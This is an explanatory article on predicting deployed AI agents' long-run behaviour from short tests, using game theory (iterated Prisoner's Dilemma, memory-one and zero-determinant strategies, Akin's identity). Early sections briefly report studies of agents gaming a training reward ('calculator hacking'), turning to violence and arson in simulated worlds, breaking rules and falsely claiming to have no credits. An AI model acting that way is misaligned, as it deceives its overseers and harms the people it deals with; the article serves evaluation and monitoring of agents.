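# Predicting the long-run outcomes of deployed AI agents from a few statistics of their behaviour

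## The forecasting problem and the concepts it needs

An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Most current agents consist of a large language model plus software that gives it memory and tools, and companies use them to handle customer service, assist with research and manage computing infrastructure. An agent may deal with the same customers, suppliers and other agents many times, and each exchange can affect the next. The forecasting problem is to predict the long-run outcome of these repeated dealings from a small amount of information about the agent's behaviour. Most of the relevant theory comes from game theory, probability and statistics, and much of it is decades older than language models.

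### Short tests, long deployments

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emergence World* that tests of agents last minutes or hours, while the agents may run for weeks or months. Some have no planned end. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely, sleeping most of the time and waking when an event arrives to do some work and save information about it. Since the saved information carries over, an agent's thousandth run can depend on its first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

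Nobody can simulate every possible history in advance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, notes that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Even two parties with two actions each can produce about a million histories in ten rounds (4¹⁰), and more than 10⁶⁰ in a hundred.

Sampling is the obvious substitute. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour category and a release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low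 by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, and later found 35.2. They trace most of that error to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which better engineering might fix. A more basic limit is that the method looks only one reply ahead, so it may miss users and the model adapting to each other. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, so one reply may well be enough to estimate misbehaviour rates in chat, but it is not enough to predict where a long relationship between a user and a model settles.

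Akkil and colleagues ask whether the first hours or days of a deployment contain enough information to forecast the rest. They ran five simulated worlds of ten agents each for 15 days, with the same rules and starting conditions, and varied only the language models behind the agents. Ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and committed no recorded crimes. Ten running on Grok 4.1 Fast turned to violence and arson, and all were dead within four days. The worlds visibly differed within the first week, from which the researchers infer that early warning is feasible, though it would be an overstatement to call this a successful forecast.

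They identify the separation afterwards, without having registered predictions, and they report one representative run per world. In the world that collapsed by day four, the early signal and the final outcome were the same event.

Existing theory is of little use for these forecasts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, finds no general, empirically validated theory of how the agents' behaviour degrades over long runs.

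### When a summary is sufficient

An agent's *policy*, which game theorists call its *strategy*, is the rule by which it chooses its next action given what has happened so far. This rule belongs to the whole agent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that behaviour arises from the model together with its memory, tools and past interactions. A *counterpart* is a person, firm or other AI agent that the agent deals with. The *long-run outcome* is what their interactions settle into, such as average payoffs, the share of time spent in each state, or whether some quantity stays bounded. A *summary* is a short list of numbers computed from the policy or from a record of the agent's behaviour.

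Ronald Fisher's idea of sufficiency, introduced around 1920, gives a precise answer to a question related to how short the list can be. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to learn p, its probability of heads. Any particular sequence with h heads has probability p^h × (1 − p)^(10 − h), regardless of their order. HHHHHTTTTT and HTHTHTHTHT are therefore equally probable for every value of p, so someone who knows that five heads came up learns nothing more about p from the full sequence. The number of heads is called a *sufficient statistic* for p.

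The argument depends on the tosses being independent. If the coin tended to repeat its last result, the two sequences would be very different evidence, and the head count would not reflect the difference.

In forecasting, the thing to compress is a policy and the thing to preserve is its future. A *sufficient summary* fixes the forecast: two policies with the same summary lead to the same long-run outcome. Write S(π) for the summary of policy π, and O(π, c, T) for the outcome when an agent with that policy faces counterpart c for T rounds. Then S is sufficient for the outcome O, the class of counterparts C and the horizon T when

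S(π) = S(π′) implies O(π, c, T) = O(π′, c, T) for every c in C.

If the outcome depends on chance, O is an expected value or a probability. The complete policy trivially passes this test, so the interesting cases are short summaries that also pass.

A claim that a summary is sufficient has to specify the outcome, the class of counterparts and the time horizon. The question "Is this agent trustworthy?" specifies none of these, so it has no sufficient summary. There may be one for "What will it earn on average over 1,000 rounds against counterparts who never change their rule?" The counterparts matter a good deal in practice. In *Emergence World*, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% when they lived in a mixed population, so the rate from either setting would have been a poor forecast for the other.

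*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes something close to an empirical test of sufficiency. A tester runs the agent on short stages from fixed checkpoints, uses those stages to predict the full-length result, and measures how far the result of an uninterrupted run differs from the prediction. A difference near zero would mean that, for that task, the short stages contained the information needed for the forecast.

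### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The definition is easier to grasp in a setting simple enough to calculate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives the traditional payoffs, which come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod (the player's own payoff stands first):

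| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the counterpart does: 5 instead of 3 if the counterpart cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the counterpart defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any payoffs in the same order produce the dilemma. Some authors also require that mutual cooperation give each player at least as much as taking turns to exploit each other. These payoffs meet that condition, since cooperation gives 3 a round and taking turns gives an average of 2.5. The entry traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

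Repeating a game lets each player reward or punish the other's earlier moves, but it also makes the outcome hard to deduce from self-interest alone. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, cite the Folk Theorem, under which a long enough game has equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) for nearly any payoff that a rational player would accept. Predicting the outcome therefore requires some knowledge of the policies the players actually use.

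Three strategies come up often. An *always-defect* player always defects. A *tit-for-tat* player cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's last move. A *generous tit-for-tat* player does the same, except that they answer a defection with cooperation one time in three, a rate that is specific to these payoffs. All three strategies are *reactive*, meaning that each move depends only on the counterpart's last action. Two probabilities therefore describe each strategy, where p is the chance of cooperating after the counterpart cooperated and q is the chance of cooperating after the counterpart defected. Always-defect is (0, 0), tit-for-tat is (1, 0) and generous tit-for-tat is (1, 1/3). A *memory-one* strategy also depends on the player's own last action, so it needs four probabilities.

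### Markov chains and the long run

A *Markov chain* is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Repeated play is a Markov chain if both players look back no further than the previous round.

Suppose two players, Ann and Bob, both use tit-for-tat but slip 1% of the time, so that p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. One thread of play consists of Ann's move in round 1, Bob's response in round 2, Ann's response to that in round 3, and so on. Each move in the thread is either a cooperation or a defection and depends only on the move before it, so the thread is a two-state Markov chain. If one move is a cooperation with probability x, the next is a cooperation with probability 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x).

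Starting from certain cooperation, x goes from 1 to 0.99 to 0.9802 and keeps falling. It levels off where the next value equals the present one:

x = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), so 0.02x = 0.01 and x = 0.5.

The chain's *stationary distribution*, the long-run share of time it spends in each state, is half cooperation and half defection. Once the chain reaches these shares, they no longer change. The same algebra gives x = q / (1 − p + q) as the long-run share of cooperation for any two players who use the same reactive strategy. For generous tit-for-tat that defects by mistake 1% of the time after the other player cooperates (p = 0.99, q = 1/3), x is about 0.971.

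| Steps after certain cooperation | Tit-for-tat with errors | Generous tit-for-tat with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 97.1% |
| 100 | 56.6% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 97.1% |

Bob's first move starts a second thread that runs alongside the first without affecting it, so in the long run the two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four cells of the payoff table. Their average payoff is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, the same as two players tossing fair coins would earn. Grim credits Molander with showing in 1985 that any amount of random noise gives a pair of tit-for-tat players this average. The generous pair averages 2.97.

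A short test would hardly distinguish the two pairs. Over the first ten rounds, the tit-for-tat players cooperate 96% of the time on average and the generous players 98%. The influence of the opening is multiplied by p − q at each step, which is 0.98 for the first pair and about 0.66 for the second, so the first pair needs hundreds of rounds to approach its long-run cooperation rate. A cooperation rate measured over ten rounds might therefore be an adequate summary for a ten-round horizon but completely inadequate for a thousand rounds.

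Errors also simplify the mathematics. When they allow every state to follow every other, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*), so the first move doesn't affect the long-run average. When tit-for-tat players make no errors, the formula for x gives zero divided by zero. Two such players who open with cooperation each earn 3 a round forever, and two who open with defection each earn 1. Predicting their payoffs therefore requires the opening move as well as p and q.

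The class of counterparts can matter just as much. A tester who records only how often an agent cooperates with a counterpart that moves at random can't distinguish a tit-for-tat agent from one that tosses a coin each round, because both cooperate half the time. Both also earn 2.25 a round in this setting. Against always-defect, however, the tit-for-tat agent earns 1 a round in the long run, while the coin-tosser earns 0.5 and always-defect earns 3 against it.

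If the outcome of interest is the length of bad spells, the long-run share of time spent in each cell is not enough to predict it. Ann and Bob spend the same share of time in each cell as a pair of coin-tossers and earn the same average payoff. But a spell of mutual defection lasts about 50 rounds on average for Ann and Bob, and 1.3 rounds for the coin-tossers.

Even with a sufficient summary, a small measurement error can cause a large forecasting error. If q is 0.02 instead of 0.01 for both Ann and Bob, long-run cooperation is 67% instead of 50%.

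### Why this game, and what it leaves out

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the natural test case because its theory is the most complete. Wolfe and Plotkin call it the canonical framework for studying reciprocity, and researchers on learning agents also use it as a testbed. Simple strategies have some empirical support. Baek and colleagues cite experiments in which rules that depend only on the last interaction describe most human play well, though the average rate of past cooperation also matters.

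Real agents can talk, choose among many actions and walk away, none of which the game allows. Letting players walk away is enough to change the analysis. In a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, players may opt out for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium. Talk is even harder to reduce to two actions. In the *Emergence World* run with no recorded crimes, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent claimed to have no credits left when the ledger showed it had some, so a count of crimes would miss these false claims.

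Policies also change. Wolfe and Plotkin simulate populations whose members keep adjusting p and q to earn more. Whether a population ends in defection or in generous cooperation depends on how much its members differ in learning speed, which no measurement of their initial p and q would reveal. Nobody appears to have completed a forecast from a short summary of behaviour for a deployed agent, so the game is better evidence of how such forecasts work than of how well they would perform in deployment.

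Anyone who proposes a summary should therefore say what must be measured to compute it, and whether an outside auditor with limited access to the agent can measure it. They should also say which long-run outcome it predicts, against which counterparts and over what horizon, and what would make the prediction fail, such as a longer memory, a counterpart who learns or a change in the agent's own behaviour.

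## Four cooperation probabilities and the outcomes they fix

If both players use memory-one strategies, their eight cooperation probabilities are usually enough to calculate each player's long-run payoff without simulating the game. Researchers studying reciprocity have relied on this calculation since the 1990s, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) still starts from it.

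### From four probabilities to two payoffs

Each outcome lists the agent's move first, so CD means the agent cooperated and the counterpart defected. The agent's strategy is (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), its probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. The counterpart's strategy, (p₁′, p₂′, p₃′, p₄′), is defined the same way but with the counterpart's own move first, so a round that is CD for the agent is DC for the counterpart.

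| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A grim trigger player cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1.

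The players choose independently within a round, so the chance of each next outcome is a product of two probabilities. After CD, for instance, the agent cooperates with probability p₂ and the counterpart with probability p₃′, which makes the chance of CC in the next round p₂p₃′. Baek and colleagues write out all sixteen products, which form the transition matrix of a Markov chain:

| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
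|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁p₁′ | p₁(1 − p₁′) | (1 − p₁)p₁′ | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₁′) |
| CD | p₂p₃′ | p₂(1 − p₃′) | (1 − p₂)p₃′ | (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃′) |
| DC | p₃p₂′ | p₃(1 − p₂′) | (1 − p₃)p₂′ | (1 − p₃)(1 − p₂′) |
| DD | p₄p₄′ | p₄(1 − p₄′) | (1 − p₄)p₄′ | (1 − p₄)(1 − p₄′) |

Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD in the stationary distribution, where each share equals the total that flows into it. For CC this means

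v₁ = v₁p₁p₁′ + v₂p₂p₃′ + v₃p₃p₂′ + v₄p₄p₄′.

The other three columns give similar equations. One of the four is redundant, and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 takes its place. The average payoffs per round then follow directly:

agent: 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄

counterpart: 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄.

The agent's cooperation rate is v₁ + v₂.

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in the last of the four numbers, but that one difference can change the outcome greatly. If two grim trigger players each slip 1% of the time, both cooperate after CC with probability 0.99² = 0.9801. After anything else, both cooperate only if both slip, which has probability 0.0001. So v₁ = 0.9801v₁ + 0.0001(1 − v₁), which gives v₁ = 0.005. These players cooperate in 1.5% of rounds and earn 1.04 each. Two win-stay, lose-shift players with the same error rate also try to cooperate after DD, which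 raises v₁ to 0.961. They cooperate in 97.1% of rounds and earn 2.95 each.

If both pairs open with cooperation, they behave identically until the first round in which both players defect (DD). In a 20-round test, either pair would cooperate in every round about two times in three. The pairs differ only in their probability of cooperating after DD, which a tester can't measure if DD never occurs.

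### The reactive case, and why an average is not enough

For reactive strategies the algebra reduces to one line. With p and q as before, let r = p − q, which measures how strongly the agent responds to the counterpart's last move. If the counterpart cooperates with probability y in one round, the agent cooperates in the next with probability

py + q(1 − y) = q + ry.

In the same way, the counterpart responds to an agent that cooperates with probability x by cooperating with probability q′ + r′x. In the long run both rates stay put, so x = q + ry and y = q′ + r′x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

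x = (q + r·q′) / (1 − r·r′).

The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, which cover Nowak and Sigmund's work from 1990 and 1992, derive the same formula by following the probabilities round by round. This derivation also shows how fast the effect of the opening moves fades. Every two rounds, the gap between the current cooperation rate and the long-run rate is multiplied by r·r′.

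Take an agent with (0.95, 0.20) and a counterpart with (0.90, 0.30). Then r = 0.75, r′ = 0.60 and r·r′ = 0.45, so

x = (0.20 + 0.75 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.425 / 0.55 ≈ 0.773.

The agent cooperates about 77% of the time and the counterpart about 76%. After ten rounds less than 2% of the opening's influence remains.

As with Ann and Bob, the two moves within a round belong to separate threads and are independent, so multiplying the rates gives the share of each outcome. CC occurs in 0.773 × 0.764 = 59% of rounds, CD in 18%, DC in 17% and DD in 5%. The agent earns 2.69 a round and the counterpart 2.74. *Direct Reciprocity*, an online textbook chapter, checks the method with a long simulated match between the strategies (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1). The formula predicts payoffs of 1.94 and 2.57, and the simulation gave 1.95 and 2.58.

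Now suppose a different agent ignores the counterpart and cooperates at random 77.3% of the time. Against the same counterpart, it produces exactly the same cooperation rate, four shares and payoffs for both players as the reactive agent. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, prove a general version of this for additive games, where each payoff is the sum of two parts, one depending on each player's move. If a reactive player's finite-memory opponent is replaced by one who ignores history but plays each action as often as the original did, neither player's payoff changes. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 isn't additive, but the swap works here because both players are reactive and their moves are independent.

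Like tit-for-tat and the coin-tosser, the two agents part ways as soon as the counterpart changes:

| Counterpart | Reactive agent cooperates | Payoffs (agent, counterpart) | Random agent cooperates | Payoffs (agent, counterpart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.30) | 77% | 2.69, 2.74 | 77% | 2.69, 2.74 |
| Always-defect | 20% | 0.80, 1.80 | 77% | 0.23, 4.09 |
| Always-cooperate | 95% | 3.10, 2.85 | 77% | 3.45, 2.32 |

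So an average cooperation rate is not a sufficient summary for any class of counterparts that includes both (0.90, 0.30) and always-defect. The difference also matters to a self-interested counterpart, which earns more by always defecting than by always cooperating against the random agent (4.09 instead of 2.32) but less against the reactive agent (1.80 instead of 2.85).

A tester can't distinguish the reactive agent from the random one by the averages in a transcript, but can do so by sorting the same rounds by the counterpart's previous move. The reactive agent cooperates in 95% of rounds after the counterpart cooperates and 20% after it defects, while the random agent cooperates in 77% of rounds in both cases.

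### Counterparts who remember more

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, prove that if the same game is repeated indefinitely, a counterpart who remembers many rounds can't achieve any outcome that one who remembers only the last round couldn't. A tester therefore doesn't need to try counterparts with longer memories, even though real counterparts may have them.

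Payoffs in a round depend only on the two moves made in that round. A memory-one agent's move depends only on the round before, and once that round is known, the older history tells nothing more about what the agent will do. The counterpart's move may depend on the older history, but the agent can't respond to the reasons behind it. For each of the four possible last rounds, one can therefore average over everything older:

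P(cooperate | last round) = Σ P(cooperate | last round, older history) × P(older history | last round),

where the sum runs over all older histories. The four averages define a memory-one strategy. If the counterpart switched to it, the long-run shares of CC, CD, DC and DD would stay the same, and so would both payoffs. From the agent's side, Press and Dyson write, the longer history is "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator".

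For example, tit-for-two-tats defects only if the other player defected in both of the last two rounds. Suppose a counterpart using this strategy meets the agent with (0.95, 0.20). The last round alone determines the counterpart's next move, except when the counterpart cooperated and the agent defected. The next move then depends on whether the agent also defected in the round before. In the long run, the agent has done so in 1 of every 21 such cases, and the counterpart cooperates in the other 20. The equivalent memory-one strategy is therefore (1, 20/21, 1, 0). With either strategy, the counterpart earns 2.85 a round and the agent earns 3.09.

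The fraction 20/21 is specific to this pairing. Against an agent that tosses a coin each round, the same tit-for-two-tats player cooperates in that situation two-thirds of the time, so the equivalent strategy is (1, 2/3, 1, 0). Press and Dyson point out that computing the short equivalent requires first playing or simulating the long strategy for long enough to measure these averages.

The same averaging works when the counterpart changes strategy from round to round. Press and Dyson prove this for agents using their zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs, but the proof requires only that the agent's four probabilities stay fixed.

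If an agent has a memory-one strategy, its four probabilities and its opening move are its complete policy, so by definition they are a sufficient summary against every counterpart. The useful result for forecasting is that a tester can find the full range of long-run outcomes by trying only memory-one counterparts.

With a reactive agent the search is shorter still. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove that someone who faces a reactive player gains nothing by keeping track of that player's moves. It is enough to condition on one's own last move, and there is always a best reply that involves no randomness. That leaves three patterns to check. Against the agent with (0.95, 0.20), they work out as follows:

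| Counterpart's pattern | Counterpart earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.85 | 3.10 |
| Always defect | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Alternate | 2.70 | 2.33 |

No counterpart, however sophisticated, can average more than 2.85 against this agent in the long run or keep the agent's own average below 0.80. For the agent that cooperates at random 77.3% of the time, the limits are 4.09 and 0.23. These limits are computed from two numbers.

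The alternating pattern also explains why generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three. Against an agent with (1, q), a counterpart who always cooperates earns 3, and one who alternates earns (5 + 3q)/2, which is more than 3 when q is above 1/3. Always defecting earns more than 3 only when q is above 1/2. The lecture notes on Nowak and Sigmund's work give the best level of forgiveness as the smaller of these two thresholds, 1/3. In additive games there is no need to check alternation, because *Can I afford to remember less than you?* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2025) proves that some best reply to a reactive player repeats one move forever.

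### Payoff-complete strategy spaces

Press and Dyson's argument covers long-run averages and agents that remember whole rounds. A deployed agent may remember only part of a round, or parts of several, and its deployment may end. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) derives a much more general condition under which a counterpart's extra memory makes no difference.

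They describe a strategy by the part of the history it uses, which they call a factor. It may be easier to think of this as a record. A memory-one player's record is the last round. All strategies that use the same record form a strategy space. A space is *payoff-complete* if any counterpart of an agent from the space could be replaced by a strategy from the space without changing either player's payoff. It is *best-reply-complete* if every strategy in it has a best reply in it. Best-reply-completeness is enough for someone who only wants to know how well the agent can be exploited. A forecaster also cares about counterparts that play poorly and about the agent's own payoff, so payoff-completeness is the relevant property.

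The theorem has four conditions:

- Players discount the future, so that each round counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to a game that continues after each round with probability δ. If δ is 0.99, it lasts 100 rounds on average.
- The game may change from round to round, but only among finitely many states.
- The agent's record depends only on the last k rounds, for some fixed k.
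- The agent can update the record round by round: the old record, the newest moves and the new state of the game determine the new record.

If all four hold, any strategy of the counterpart, even one with unlimited memory, can be replaced by a strategy based on the agent's record without changing either player's expected payoff. The same replacement works for every payoff table. It comes from the agent's own strategy space if the record treats the two players alike, as the full last round does, and otherwise from the mirror image of that space. For example, a reactive agent looks at the counterpart's last move, so the counterpart needs to look only at its own last move.

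Memory-one strategies meet the conditions. With discounting, the summary also needs a fifth number, the agent's probability of cooperating in the first round, because that round carries its own weight. Without discounting, Press and Dyson's proof covers memory-one strategies, but LaPorte and colleagues leave the general case open.

They also give an example in which a player reduces its strategy from four numbers to three. The first player cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 1/4 after a mixed round (one in which exactly one player cooperated), and 0 after mutual defection. After a mixed round, the second player cooperates with probability 1 if it was the lone defector and 1/4 if it was the lone cooperator. It is the lone cooperator three times as often as the lone defector, so its average probability of cooperating after a mixed round is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. If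 it instead uses 7/16 after every mixed round and keeps its other two probabilities, both players get the same payoffs as before.

The condition about updating rules out even a very natural summary. Suppose the agent records only how many times the counterpart cooperated in the last two rounds. If the count is one and the counterpart now defects, the agent can't work out the new count from the old one, because it doesn't know which of the two earlier moves was the cooperation. The count stays at one if it was the more recent move, but falls to zero if it was the older one, which drops out of the window.

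LaPorte and colleagues give an example of how testing an agent like this can go wrong. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. The agent always cooperates if its counterpart cooperated in both of the last two rounds, cooperates with probability 0.85 if the counterpart cooperated in one of them, and never cooperates if it cooperated in neither. If a tester tries only counterparts that likewise react to the agent's last two moves, none of them earns more than the 2.00 a round that the agent earns against a copy of itself, so full cooperation looks stable.

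This fails against a counterpart that alternates between cooperating and defecting. Its last two moves always include exactly one cooperation, so the agent cooperates with probability 0.85 every round, and the counterpart earns 3 × 0.85 − 0.5 = 2.05. The counterpart gains only 0.05, but the agent's payoff falls from 2.00 to 3 × 0.5 − 0.85 = 0.65.

Letting the counterpart count its own cooperations over two rounds, the mirror image of the agent's record, doesn't quite fix the problem. While it alternates between cooperating and defecting, the count is always one, so it can't use the count to choose its next move. The best it can do with the count alone is repeat two cooperations and a defection, for an average of 2.03. To reach 2.05, it has to know the order of its last two moves.

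Remembering the order is also the general remedy, because adding detail to a bounded record eventually makes it updatable. All 15 possible records of a single round are updatable, but only 78,721 of the roughly ten billion possible records of two rounds are. Most of the rest would be hard to interpret, and LaPorte and colleagues doubt that they matter in practice. However, a designer of monitoring statistics might pick a count over a recent window, which is not updatable.

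*Should I remember more than you?*, by Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, introduces the idea of an updatable record and proves that any strategy based on such a record has a best reply based on the same record, with or without discounting. It also gives a game in which this fails for a record that isn't updatable. The agent rewards the counterpart for choosing one action in round 1 and the other in round 3, but the record is the same before both rounds, so a counterpart who sees only the record can't plan to do both. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses a result of this kind for AI agents, proving that, under discounting, an agent facing opponents who look back a fixed number of rounds has a best reply that looks back no further.

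For agents with longer reactive memories, the summary needed for a particular question may be shorter than the strategy. An agent that reacts to the counterpart's last two moves has four probabilities, for CC, CD, DC and DD in the counterpart's moves. Glynatsi and colleagues ask when full cooperation with such an agent is an equilibrium, if cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. They find three conditions:

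- The probability after CC is 1.
- The average of the probabilities after CD and DC is at most 1 − c/(2b).
- The probability after DD is at most 1 − c/b.

The answer depends only on the average of the two middle probabilities, so the order of the moves doesn't affect it. In LaPorte and colleagues' example, c is 1 and b is 3, which makes the limit on that average 0.833. The agent's average of 0.85 is just above the limit, which is why alternating is advantageous.

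### Agents with longer memories, and decisive first moves

All of these results protect the tester against complicated counterparts. None of them protects the tester against a complicated agent.

If the agent under audit plays tit-for-two-tats and the tester chooses each move by coin toss, sorting the agent's moves by the previous round gives (1, 2/3, 1, 0), the averages calculated above. These numbers are accurate against the coin-tossing tester but may not hold against other counterparts. From them, the tester would predict that the agent cooperates 83% of the time with a counterpart who alternates between cooperating and defecting, and that the counterpart earns 3.5 a round. But this counterpart never defects twice in a row, so the agent always cooperates and the counterpart earns 4.

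Longer memories require many more probabilities. Glynatsi and colleagues note that a memory-two strategy already needs 16, and each further round multiplies the number by four. Agents that save notes between sessions may react to something that happened hundreds of rounds ago, which no fixed window captures. Payoff-completeness then no longer applies, because it requires bounded memory. The best-reply theorem of Levínský and colleagues may still hold, since it requires only that the record is updatable. A running tally of broken promises would qualify, but the tester would have to know that the agent keeps one.

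Forecasters usually want to know which outcomes are likely, while completeness concerns which are possible. LaPorte and colleagues warn that random memory-one counterparts may produce a different spread of payoffs from random memory-two counterparts, even though each memory-two strategy has a memory-one equivalent. A tester who samples random memory-one counterparts could therefore find the right extremes but the wrong frequencies. *Reply to Sacco* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) adds that a strategy from a complete space need not earn much against a mixture of opponents.

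Long and short memories are equivalent only within a single pairing, not for a player who has to use the same strategy against several different opponents. For each of 152 pairs of memory-one opponents, *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) compares the best memory-one reply with an optimised 17-parameter strategy that has a longer memory. The longer-memory strategy never did worse and often did better, presumably because a player who remembers more can work out which opponent it is facing. A firm that deals with many different agents is in the same position, so how it treats any one of them may depend on more than that agent's four probabilities.

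The long-run shares may depend on the opening move if some probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, as they do for two tit-for-tat players who make no errors. A player using the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), which Press and Dyson describe as "always cooperate or never cooperate", repeats its own first move forever, whatever the counterpart does. Two agents can therefore have these same four probabilities even though one cooperates in every round and the other never does.

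Errors eventually remove this dependence, but that can take many rounds. If the agent makes an error once in a thousand rounds, its strategy is (0.999, 0.999, 0.001, 0.001) and its long-run cooperation rate is 50% whatever its first move. A hundred rounds after the opening, it still has a 91% chance of repeating that first move.

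## Payoff limits that a fixed strategy imposes on every counterpart

A tester who knows only an agent's four cooperation probabilities can rule out many combinations of payoffs, whoever the counterpart is. To calculate the agent's payoff, the tester also needs the counterpart's four probabilities.

### Akin's identity

Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the chances of CC, CD, DC and DD in some round, with the agent's move first as before. The agent cooperates in that round with probability v₁ + v₂, and in the next with probability p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Its cooperation probability therefore changes by

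(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄.

If we add up these changes over many rounds, everything cancels except the last cooperation probability minus the first. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the total change is never larger than 1, however long the game lasts. The average change per round shrinks to zero, and the long-run shares satisfy

(1 − p₁)v₁ + (1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄.

The left side is how often the agent switches from cooperation to defection, and the right side is how often it switches back. The two rates must be equal because the agent cannot stop cooperating twice without starting again in between.

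This equation is called Akin's identity, after the mathematician Ethan Akin. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2013) credits the short proof above to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. The proof uses only the agent's probabilities, so the identity holds even if the counterpart has unlimited memory, learns, or changes its plan every round.

The bound of 1 holds even if the long-run shares don't exist. Suppose a counterpart cooperates for a while, then defects for three times as long, then cooperates for three times as long as that, and so on. Its average cooperation rate never settles. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, points out that earlier proofs for undiscounted games assumed a limit that doesn't exist in such a case, and proves the bound for any number of rounds without that assumption. The result can therefore be used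 for deployments that end. After 1,000 rounds, for example, the two sides of the identity, computed from average shares so far, differ by at most 0.001.

### Strategies that tie the two payoffs together

The average payoffs are also weighted sums of the four shares. If the weights in the identity match those of some combination of the two average payoffs, the identity becomes an equation about payoffs that holds whatever the counterpart does. Strategies with this property are called *zero-determinant* strategies, because Press and Dyson found them by setting a determinant to zero.

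Their main example is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). To check it, call whatever a player earns above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, that player's surplus:

| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the identity (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) | −2/13 | −1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |
| The same weights times 26 | −4 | −13 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent's surplus | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Counterpart's surplus | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
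| Agent's surplus minus three times the counterpart's | −4 | −13 | 7 | 0 |

The second and last rows are identical. By Akin's identity, the long-run average of the second row is zero, so the last row also averages zero, and the agent's surplus is always three times the counterpart's. If the counterpart always defects, both earn 1. If it tosses a coin, the agent earns 2.56 and the counterpart 1.52. If it always cooperates, the agent earns 3.73 and the counterpart 1.91, which is the most either can get.

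Press and Dyson call such a strategy *extortionate*. A counterpart can raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's three times as much. The agent can choose a factor larger than three. As the factor grows, the agent's best possible payoff approaches 13/3, but the counterpart's falls towards 1, which leaves the counterpart almost no reason to cooperate.

Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, describe the whole family with one formula:

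agent's payoff − O = χ × (counterpart's payoff − O).

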